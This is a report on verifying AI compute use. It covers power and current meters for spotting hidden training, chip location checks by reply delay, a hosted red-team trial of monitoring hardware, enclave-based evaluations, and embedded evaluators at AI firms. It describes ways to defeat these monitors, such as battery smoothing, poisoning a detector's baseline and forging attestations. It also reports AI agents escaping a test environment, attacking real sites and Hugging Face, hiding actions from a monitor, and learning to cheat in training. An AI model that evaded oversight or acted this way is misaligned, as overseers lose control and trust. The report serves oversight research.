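A chip draws more power when more of its circuits are working, so a site's electricity use gives a rough total of its computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham took measurements on A100s and found the margin of error wide enough to hide a good deal of work. Changes in power over time give more information about the kind of work.

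Training keeps thousands of chips near their rated power for days or months. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that when many chips fall idle together, a site's power can drop within seconds towards an idle level of 20 to 25 per cent. Inference power depends on customers' requests, which arrive at random, so its peaks and dips tend to cancel out. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3 per cent of the power supply to spare and inference about 21 per cent.

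In April 2026, Ansari (2026) wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power. Several studies appeared in the following months. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used Nvidia's built-in chip sensors, which report power, temperature, memory use and other quantities. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around a chip's power cables to sense the current's magnetic field. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of coil but a different detection method. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a single meter covered a whole data centre.

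| Study | What the instrument reads | Tested on | Without disguise | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | A chip's own sensors, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip, 10 million times a second | 1,610 five-second recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
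| Kimpson | Current to one chip, 200,000 times a second | 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows detected | At least 99.9% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site, 20 times a second | Simulated data | At least 96% of five-minute windows detected | 27% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different workloads, recording lengths and disguises.

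### Built-in sensors and clamped coils

Reading the built-in sensors adds almost no overhead for the host. Rahman and Tajdari also found that a classifier trained on one type of data-centre chip was over 90% accurate on other types, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that involved no training. At 300 checks of such runs a day, it would raise about nine false alarms. The operator's software reads the sensors, so it could replay old readings from permitted work in place of current ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware protection will prevent this.

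An outside coil avoids that problem because the verifier owns it. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded one H200, hosted by Amodo, as it ran 17 models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Training stood out mainly when the chip updated the model's weights. Moving data to and from memory limits the speed of this step, so power dips briefly.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways, such as slowing it down or mixing it with inference. To see how well the detector worked against an unfamiliar disguise, they tested it on each one after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth mixed LoRA training with a large amount of inference, which made the dips short and rare, and the detector caught only 48% to 88%. Adding a rule that checks for the dip itself raised detection to at least 98%, but they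 designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would work against a new one. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson's method needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records the chip doing its declared work, which here was answering questions and sitting idle, and the detector flags anything that looks different. It caught all 188 episodes in which the operator switched between inference and hidden training, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if the rate held, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

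The detector's weak point is the recording of declared work that it uses to set its alarm threshold. It sets the threshold so that 5% of the recorded windows would exceed it. If an operator secretly trains for 5% of the recording, the threshold rises to the level of training. In one test, adding a minute and a half of training to 28 minutes of recording was enough. The detector then missed all the training that ran alongside inference and raised no extra alarms to warn the verifier. A check with ordinary training wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the detector still flagged over 99% of that.

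The verifier therefore needs to know what the chip is doing during the recording. One option is to wipe the machine first and load only approved software. This requires much more access than clamping a coil to a cable, but only briefly.

A coil may also reveal more than the host wants. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used such physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks, as well as users' text. Their detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, so the parties could agree on an instrument that takes readings less often. That should reduce what leaks, but testers would have to measure by how much in a trial.

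### One meter for the whole site

A meter on the main supply is the least intrusive option for the host, since nobody has to touch the servers. It is meant to detect training from regular swings in the site's power use. During training, the chips compute together and then exchange gradients, about once a second, so power use rises and falls at that pace.

The pace of training drifts, for example when one slow chip delays all the others. In simulations, a standard test for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of training runs with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. Their version splits five minutes of readings into 16-second pieces, finds the strongest rhythms in each, and looks for a rhythm that changes slowly from piece to piece.

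The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to about a third, because the rise and fall in power cancelled out.

Varying the amount of work greatly from step to step was the only one of the eight simulated disguises that often defeated the method. This doesn't slow the chips, but the model learns less from each step. In a test with a 30-million-parameter model, the operator needed between 93% and 267% more computing to reach the same result. It is unknown whether training a frontier model this way would require a similar increase.

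A battery may be a bigger problem, because a data centre's operator could charge it while the chips communicate and discharge it while they compute, so that the meter shows a steady load. The chips would lose no speed, and the operator would have an innocent explanation, since grid operators also want data centres to smooth their demand. The verifier could put a second meter on the battery or between the battery and the chips.

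Sites that follow the rules can also trigger false alarms. Processing a large batch of documents may produce a regular rhythm in power use, and the A100's power management creates one whenever its load varies. The simulated false-alarm rate holds only if real inference resembles the model Kimpson and colleagues made up for it, and nobody has checked that model against a real site. A developer could settle much of this uncertainty by sharing a few weeks of meter readings and an honest record of what the chips were doing.

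### How delay limits distance

Traffic and power readings are useful only if the verifier knows which chips it is measuring. Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that attestation can already identify a genuine Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. Timing the chip's signed reply also shows the farthest away it could be.

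Suppose a buyer says that an accelerator is in Singapore. A server at a known address in Singapore sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. The operator can't prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time. The greatest possible distance is:

distance = delay × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. Shenzhen, in China, is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

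An operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a chip can seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may just be busy. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. This widens the circle of possible locations to 600 kilometres. The circle then covers much of Malaysia and part of Indonesia, so the check can rule out China but not a data centre across the border. Timing replies to servers in other places can narrow the area, because the chip has to be inside every server's circle.

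The time the chip takes to sign the number adds uncertainty. If a reply takes 7 milliseconds and the verifier subtracts 3 for signing, it gets the same 400 kilometres in fibre. But if the chip really signs in 1 millisecond, it could be 600 kilometres away. Subtracting nothing is safer but gives a larger circle.

The main weakness is that someone could extract the chip's signing key, leave a small computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place, and move the chip anywhere. The verifier also gets no response from a chip that is switched off or disconnected, and may have to send an inspector to find it.

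### Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software of this kind. The software would estimate a chip's position partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, and Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips.

Nvidia has opposed compulsory controls inside its chips. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that built-in backdoors and kill switches would give hackers and hostile states a way to attack the chips, and that monitoring software should be optional and under the user's control. This objection applies more strongly to a switch that can disable a chip than to a location check, which only needs the chip to respond to a query, though a compulsory check would still take the choice away from the customer.

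US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks mandatory for exported chips. The bill as introduced would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require these checks on advanced chips covered by export controls. Sellers who learned that a chip was in the wrong place or had been tampered with would have to report it. The 2025 text is the sponsors' proposal and does not bind companies, and Congress can change a bill considerably before voting on it.

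### An export control is not a treaty check

Export controls are meant to keep chips away from certain buyers. Ansari lists three abilities that these controls rely on but do not provide: checking who uses a chip and for what after its sale, detecting chips that smugglers send through other countries, and stopping a banned buyer from renting the same computing power or combining weaker chips. A location check helps detect smuggling but does not prevent renting, because a customer in another country can use a chip that stays in an approved data centre in, for example, Singapore.

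Under a treaty, location checks could support the chip inventory that compute accounting needs. If State A declares 100,000 accelerators at a site, State B could confirm that they are nearby and notice if some stop responding. State B would still need a tap, a bandwidth limit or a power meter to learn what the chips were doing. An external Lucid testbed combines several of these instruments.

The inventory would also start with large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although Epoch searched only for large sites. A rule about new exports would not cover chips that other countries make themselves or that smugglers have already moved.

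An American export rule would also be one-sided, because it would cover chips that American companies sell abroad but not those in American data centres. China could not use it to check whether the United States was complying. China would also have to trust an American company's software and servers, which it may be unwilling to do. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. A treaty version would need servers that both sides could inspect, and both sides' chips would have to respond to those servers.

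## Installing equipment in a working data centre and having it attacked

The engineers who tested bandwidth monitors and power sensors chose what their chips would run. In a hosted trial, the equipment is installed in a data centre that is running its own work, and a separate team tries to defeat it. The most detailed known plan for such a trial comes from Lucid Computing, a startup that sells ways to prove where and how AI models run. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), an article on an investment blog, the company has fifteen people and closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November 2026. Part of the money is for a verification cluster and first deployments with AI companies, data-centre operators and public bodies.

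Lucid Computing's European project will fit monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 accelerators, at a government-funded research institute. The project is due to last 18 months. Nearly everything publicly known about it comes from Lucid, which does not name the institute or the country. Lucid describes the project as just starting, but Amodo says the testbed is already operating, in a post published after the July 2026 letter. There were no known published results by early December 2026, so the design and targets are still the builder's plans.

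### Finding a host

The host has to let an outside firm put devices between its computers and its network, where a fault can stop real work. Lucid's host, which runs clusters for domestic users, has agreed to this.

A small host risks much less than a large one. Suppose an hour on one accelerator is worth $2 and a faulty device stops both servers for eight hours. The host loses 128 accelerator-hours, or $256. If the same fault stopped 100,000 accelerators, the lost time would be worth $1.6 million, not counting revenue lost from any customers who left.

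A team can first rehearse the physical work at a less demanding site. Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish their findings. They can learn how the cables run, who may enter and when the operator allows work on equipment. Lucid does not guarantee accelerators there, and it says the site is unsuitable for measuring the patterns that large AI workloads produce. Researchers could use the cabinet to test whether a sensor fits and sends its data correctly, but not whether it can recognise a large training run.

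### Maintenance and liability

Installing a device inside a server usually requires switching the server off. The host and the installer therefore agree on maintenance windows, when users expect interruptions, and on who may remove the new equipment if it fails outside those windows. Lucid's public description omits its terms with the institute, including who pays if a device or an attack destroys someone's work.

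According to *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an SC Media commentary for security professionals, the parties to a security test normally agree beforehand on which systems the testers may attack, which are off limits, what credentials the testers get and when they must stop. They also agree on what happens if the testers come across real users' data, and on how long to keep the evidence.

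Those terms assume that the test area is as isolated as both sides believe. In a recent case, the evaluation firm Irregular was testing an OpenAI model in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access but did. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real site.

In a hosted trial, the attacks deliberately take place close to other people's jobs. The institute could save its most destructive attacks for times when only dummy jobs are running, but it would then learn less about how those attacks affect real jobs.

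SC Media also argues that every evaluation should leave a record of the version and configuration it used and who approved them. If Lucid discovered in month ten that a sensor had been misconfigured since month six, it could use these records to discard only the affected results.

### What the equipment does

The testbed's first configuration starts with a new management card for each server. The card, called a data-centre secure control module, carries the server's start-up and security functions. Lucid Computing builds its version around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The card starts before the rest of the server and checks the firmware, the low-level software built into components. It also gives the server a cryptographic identity, which inspectors can use to check whether the server is where it should be, and signs the power readings, which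 makes later changes detectable.

Secure enclaves in the main processor and the accelerators produce signed statements about the software environment and the loaded model. A programmable network card and a device that limits data rates control what data enters and leaves. They record measurements of the traffic but don't keep its contents. They also send inference requests to randomly chosen machines, presumably so that an operator can't direct an inspector's requests to a compliant one.

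Inside the cluster, a computer that Lucid calls the assurance node compares all this evidence with the job manifest, a signed list of the work the servers are supposed to do. It applies the agreed rules and issues a receipt. Each receipt contains a hash of the one before, so an operator that deleted or rewrote one would break the chain.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
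| Where the compute runs | The server's identity, compared with an audit of its location | Machines without the card stay invisible |
| How it is used | The job manifest, compared with power and traffic readings | Forbidden work may resemble a permitted job |
| Which model is loaded | Signed statements from the enclaves | An attacker may forge a statement or exploit a flaw in an enclave |

Suppose an operator declares in the manifest that a server will answer customers' questions from midnight to six with an approved model, but trains another model instead. The operator might forge the enclave's statement, but the server could still draw too much power for the declared number of questions, and its traffic could exceed the limit. The operator would have to falsify all three kinds of evidence consistently. Lucid calls this defence in depth and says it avoids relying on any single device.

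But the layers overlap. The same card establishes the server's identity and signs its power readings, so an attacker who controlled the card could undermine two of the claims. All the evidence also passes through the assurance node, which is not on Lucid's list of attack targets.

The first configuration also collects less evidence than Cankaya's network taps would. It commits the operator only to measurements of the traffic, so a verifier can't check a request by recomputing it. The host reveals less information, but the claim about the loaded model depends on the enclaves, which Cankaya does not expect rival states to trust.

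### Checking the installation

A working monitoring device can still miss activity if someone plugs it into the wrong port or runs another cable around it. Installation assurance is the evidence that each device is genuine and correctly connected, and that nobody has moved or bypassed it since. Amodo's review of the field rates installation assurance for network taps as not on track.

A team with two servers can do most of this by hand. It can trace each cable, send a known amount of data through the network card, run a job whose power use it already knows, and compare the readings with what it did. It can also unplug a device to see whether an alarm goes off.

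A treaty would need stricter checks, such as the guards, cameras and random inspections that Cankaya proposes for network taps. He also proposes that neither state trust a digital chip made outside its own country, even after inspecting it. Few states could meet that condition with American accelerators and a startup's control cards. Lucid itself says its system is not good enough for a treaty. Aarne suggests extending attestation from single chips to the whole building, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access and entry controls they can verify.

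The added equipment can also give attackers new ways into the host's systems. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya considers programmable network cards easier to experiment with and FPGAs more secure. A trial may reasonably start with the network cards, but switching to other hardware later would mean repeating many of the attacks.

Nexithon Technologies observes that the strongest guarantees hold only when one operator controls the whole path, and that Lucid also rents out its own computing. Installing the equipment in someone else's cluster is therefore a harder test than running it on Lucid's machines.

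### Four targets

Lucid Computing has set four acceptance targets for the first configuration:

- Estimates of compute from power must be within 10% of H100 benchmarks.
- The system must detect an unauthorised change in the accelerators' location.
- It must detect network traffic above the approved limits.
- Lucid must fix every vulnerability rated high or critical that the testers find.

The 10% target applies to benchmarks, which are standard jobs with known results, not to jobs that an operator has chosen to mislead the meter. Lucid lists fraudulent power readings among the planned attacks, but it has set no limit on how large the error can be during an attack.

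The location and traffic targets have no minimum detection rate, deadline or limit on false alarms, so a system that raised an alarm constantly would meet both. Before the attacks begin, the team could measure detection rates, detection times and false alarm rates by running honest jobs and planted violations. The location tests should include moving one accelerator while its server stays in place, because the management card identifies only the server.

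The vulnerability target depends on how good the attackers are, since Lucid has nothing to fix if they find nothing. The ratings also suit this use poorly, because the standard scoring system gives a lower score to flaws that require physical access. Most intruders don't have that access, but the operator of a monitored data centre has it every day. A flaw with a medium rating could therefore defeat the whole arrangement and still fall outside the target. Lucid may also be unable to fix some flaws itself. According to Nexithon Technologies, its products rely on Intel's and Nvidia's enclave technology, and only those companies can repair their own chips.

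### Separating the builder from the attacker

Engineers who attack their own system tend to try methods they have already defended against. The project therefore has Lucid build and repair the equipment, while the institute decides how to attack it. Lucid does not review the attack plan in advance, so it can't strengthen only the parts the institute will test.

Some of the planned attacks replace low-level software or forge the signed statements that identify a machine. Others falsify power readings, hide traffic or overwhelm the network equipment. The institute will also look for unintended leaks of information and try to physically tamper with the hardware.

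The institute can play the cheating operator well because it runs the building and can give its attackers the access a real operator would have. But it is not fully independent, because Lucid chose the first three claims and announced the acceptance targets, and the institute has an interest in the success of a project it agreed to host. A second team with no connection to Lucid or the institute could check whether the first team had missed anything.

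The testers should record every attempt, including the failures, and whether the equipment detected it. Suppose an attack works one time in five and every failure raises an alarm. A red team that tries it 20 times has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, but a state that wants to cheat secretly has an 80% chance of being exposed on its first try. Cankaya similarly distinguishes an open attacker, who can keep trying, from a covert one, who must never fail.

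He also points out that a covert attacker can practise in secret on copies of the equipment. If practice raised the attacker's success rate from 20% to 99%, the alarms would offer little protection. The red team in an 18-month project, part of which is spent building, may have less time to practise than a determined government would.

When the red team finds a flaw, Lucid will repair it and publish the corrected firmware and software. The red team should then attack the repaired system, since a repair can fail or create another flaw. Lucid's targets require repairs but do not include another round of attacks.

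### Publishing the failures

Lucid Computing says the parties will agree on publication rules before testing begins and will publish the results whether or not the equipment withstands the attacks. This prevents Lucid from deciding whether to publish after it has seen the results. The rules still have to allow time for repairs before publication, because publishing an unrepaired flaw could endanger other users of the same equipment.

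Lucid plans to release the publication rules and the attack method with the results at the end of the project. Until then, outsiders can't tell what the parties promised or whether they changed it after a bad result. Lucid and the institute could easily solve this by publishing a hash of the rules and another of the attack plan before the first test, then releasing the documents later.

The planned releases also include the vulnerability reports, instructions for installing and checking the devices, standard formats for job manifests and receipts, and an open-source design. Other teams could use the formats and attack methods even if the first configuration failed, and Lucid considers this one of the project's main benefits. Publishing the design makes it easier for a cheater to build a copy to practise on, but secrecy would offer little lasting protection because a state that signed an agreement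 would have to study the equipment in its own data centres anyway.

### From 16 accelerators to 100,000

The trial is better at ruling designs out than at showing that they are ready. A successful attack on one server is strong evidence that the design would also fail at a large site. If the red team can forge one machine's identity, an operator can probably do the same to thousands of identical machines. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the design would hold at a large site, which has more equipment, more staff and more places to hide a bypass.

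Lucid Computing calls the step from two servers to 100,000 accelerators unsolved. It expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices in the data path and assuring their installation. A site with 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers would need 25,000 added devices if each server had one management card and one monitored network card. Servers for large training runs often have a separate network card for every accelerator, which would raise the number of network cards alone to 100,000.

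If an inspector needs half an hour to check a server, the two servers in the trial take an hour. Checking all 12,500 would take 6,250 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Inspectors could instead check 300 at random, but their chance of catching a cheater depends on how many servers the cheater needs. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in a year, at 4 × 10¹⁴ a second per accelerator, would take about 100 servers, and a sample of 300 would have a 91% chance of including at least one of them. Reaching 10²⁴ operations would take only about ten servers, and the chance would fall to 22%. These chances of catching a cheater hold only if the inspectors recognise tampering and the operator hasn't undone it before they arrive.

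The trial will also provide little evidence about how often the equipment breaks. If the four management and network cards run for the full 18 months without a fault, that is six device-years of experience, and the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as one fault per device every two years (the 95% upper limit). At that rate, 25,000 devices would have about 34 faults a day, and a cheater could try to pass off sabotage as one of them. Testing more cards on a bench would narrow this range without requiring more accelerators.

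Some parts of the design may work better at scale. With random routing between two servers, an operator can correctly guess which one will receive a request half the time. With thousands of servers, a guess would almost always be wrong. But two servers can't produce the communication patterns of a training run on thousands of chips, so the trial can't show whether the traffic limits would suit such a run.

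### What a frontier developer would add

A research institute runs different jobs from a frontier developer, so its false-alarm rate may be quite different from that of a site that serves a popular chatbot or trains a frontier model. Developers also change their software often, and each change could require approving new versions and measuring normal behaviour again.

The secrets at stake are different too. The institute may have sensitive research data, but a frontier developer's model weights would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Lucid says its system will measure and limit unintended leaks without eliminating them. A developer might reject a leak that the institute could accept.

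A frontier developer's own models could also attack the monitoring equipment. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in summer 2026 got out through a previously unknown software flaw, according to SC Media. The institute's human attackers may find many of the same weaknesses, but they can't match the speed and scale of thousands of AI agents. A later test could include such agents, with stronger isolation than OpenAI had.

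The institute also has no known reason to cheat, though it can imitate a dishonest operator. A developer or state that could gain a lead over a rival from a hidden training run might spend far more on defeating the equipment than any red team's budget allows.

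## Audit trials inside AI companies

No frontier developer is known to have hosted compute-monitoring equipment, but several have let outsiders test their models or study their safety work. These audits cover how a model behaves or how a company manages it. They are mainly relevant to two of the claims an agreement might use: that the model being served is the one that passed the tests, and that training followed the agreed code and data.

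### A test that neither side could read

A developer that sends its model to an outside tester risks leaking the weights, but if the tester sends its questions to the developer instead, the developer sees the test. In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) tried using a secure enclave to avoid both problems. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, and its author list includes four people from Anthropic and one from the institute.

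The enclave was on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used one type of accelerator, the Nvidia H100, with an AMD processor that encrypts its memory. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that the model and the questions were both public, although Harack describes the demonstration as running code on private data, which was the aim.

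Each organisation kept its asset on its own server, next to a mock version with the same format and invented contents. A researcher could write the test program using only the mock versions. Both organisations then read the program and the rules on who would receive the results, and signed their approval. Services run by Nvidia and Microsoft checked the enclave's attestation of its software. The servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over an encrypted connection only after the approvals and this check. The enclave ran the program, returned the results to the researcher and shut down, which erased whatever remained in it.

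The whole procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reaching agreement. At that pace, a verifier that needed a new approval for each of 300 daily checks would need about 134 hours of meetings a day. The parties to an agreement would therefore have to approve a checking program once and then run it on many samples.

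Using GPT-2 left the harder problems untested. GPT-2 fits easily on one accelerator, but a frontier model runs on many at once, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. The researcher could also see GPT-2's full architecture, which Anthropic would want to hide for its own models. The pilot tested how two organisations approve a computation, and Trask and colleagues report no attempt to break into the enclave. Neither side risked anything by using a public model, and a legal department that allows one into an enclave might not allow the company's newest model.

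### Real secrets on a single chip

In 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside organizations test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, with questions that Google was not supposed to see. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes AI audits, used unpublished questions from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions. OpenMined supplied the software.

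This time both sides also had code to protect. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises the partners' technical report of 27 August, reports that each side could hide parts of its program as long as those parts used only functions from an agreed list, none of which could reach the network. An evaluator could then approve code it couldn't read, because the code had no way to send the questions out.

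Rewriting all of Gemini's code to fit this rule was too much work, so Google kept some parts that the evaluators could not inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and checked the enclave's attestation, so AVERI relied on Google for part of the evidence that Google had not read AVERI's questions.

A friendly evaluator can accept that, but State B could not. It would want the attestation to come from a service that both states had examined, and it would still have to trust the makers of the chips. A good result also would not show which model customers were using, so State B would need to check the served model's hash. With those additions, an enclave could let State B ask a model in State A secret questions without sending anyone into the building.

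The technical report estimates that encryption reduces speed by less than 5%, based on Nvidia's measurements for the H100, and attributes most of the expense to legal agreements and code review. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite needed only one encrypted chip, so the next step is to test the method on a cluster. AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence, so outsiders know that the method ran but not whether AVERI found anything wrong with the model.

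### Tests that a company can refuse

Both enclave trials took place because a developer agreed to them, and ordinary government testing also depends on permission. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that this configuration blocked every serious method they had verified for getting the model to help with cyber-attacks. The institute had no independent evidence of this, so it had only OpenAI's word that the model being served was the one that had passed the tests.

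A few months later, Anthropic declined to let the same institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic had worked with the institute before and had supplied staff for the enclave pilot, so a successful trial evidently does not oblige a company to allow the next test.

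MINT Research notes that from January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. A developer that commissions its own auditor still has some influence over the result. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI and used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has suggested a rule under which audited companies can pay the auditor but not choose it.

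### METR's reviews of whole companies

A model test can't show whether a company monitors all its models or acts on warnings. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, planned to examine such practices across the industry. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR proposed regular assessments of each company's risk of losing control of its AI systems, and public reports combining these assessments. The evidence would include tests of the most advanced models and information requested from the companies.

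The resulting Frontier Risk Report came out on 19 May 2026 and covered February and March. METR's *Featured Research* lists it among work for which METR accepts no payment, although companies have provided model access and free tokens for using their models. The exercise was an early trial of access at the company level, where an agreement would also have to work. METR gathered some of the information with a questionnaire, but a verifier would also need evidence that the answers were true.

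METR has shown that it will publicly disagree with a company that gives it access. On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the section's conclusion. For example, METR criticised the sample size, questions and framing of a survey of how staff used the company's models.

Anthropic's argument also relied on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. Readers can therefore see that METR found the argument weak, but they can't check the part of that judgement that rests on private evidence.

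Reviews of this kind could still show how much of a company's research its models are doing, which compute-monitoring tools such as power meters and network taps can't measure. The signatories of the July letter worried about AI systems taking over AI research. In November METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the findings caused concern about how close leading companies were to automating the work entirely. If states wanted to limit that automation, they would need evidence from inside the companies.

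### From remote access to an escorted visit

OpenAI's terms for admitting outsiders changed considerably during 2026. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol remotely under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the reasoning the model writes before answering. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before it was published.

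From 21 July to 11 August, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

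OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to say what it had redacted. If a subject is missing, readers therefore can't tell whether the evaluators never examined it or OpenAI removed it.

During the same weeks, three researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they began with two days on site and eventually had six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

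The outside researchers could reconstruct what the agents did, but according to MINT Research the agreed terms also kept them from examining how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI itself reported that the rate of complex cheating rose during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training then reinforced the behaviour.

### The agreements of 16 November 2026

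An embedded evaluator works inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that tests of the finished model come too late to catch problems that arise in training or when a company uses the model internally before release, and that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

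Anthropic promised embedded evaluators that level of access in September, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes much of the detail.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
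| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, using Goodfire's own analysis software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring system | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from the chosen run |
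| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 500 working days between them, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. They will look into four questions:

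- Does training give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls?
- Can tests provoke such behaviour?
- Does it happen when OpenAI uses the models internally?
- Would anyone be able to detect the reasoning behind it?

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three questions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the summer's monitoring test, in which METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions on their own.

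METR would be independent in a different way, setting its own priorities and designing its own searches and experiments within one training run. OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to carry out this assessment and had only preliminarily agreed to the later one on monitoring. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, it said the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It studies how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's task is to find what OpenAI's alignment evaluations miss and how to improve them.

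An assessor that depends on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it. METR's general policy is to take no payment from companies for risk assessments. The payment terms for the other three are less clear, though OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and when assessors may publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public. Lucid Computing's red team has to allow for the same kind of delay.

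### How this compares with an employee's access

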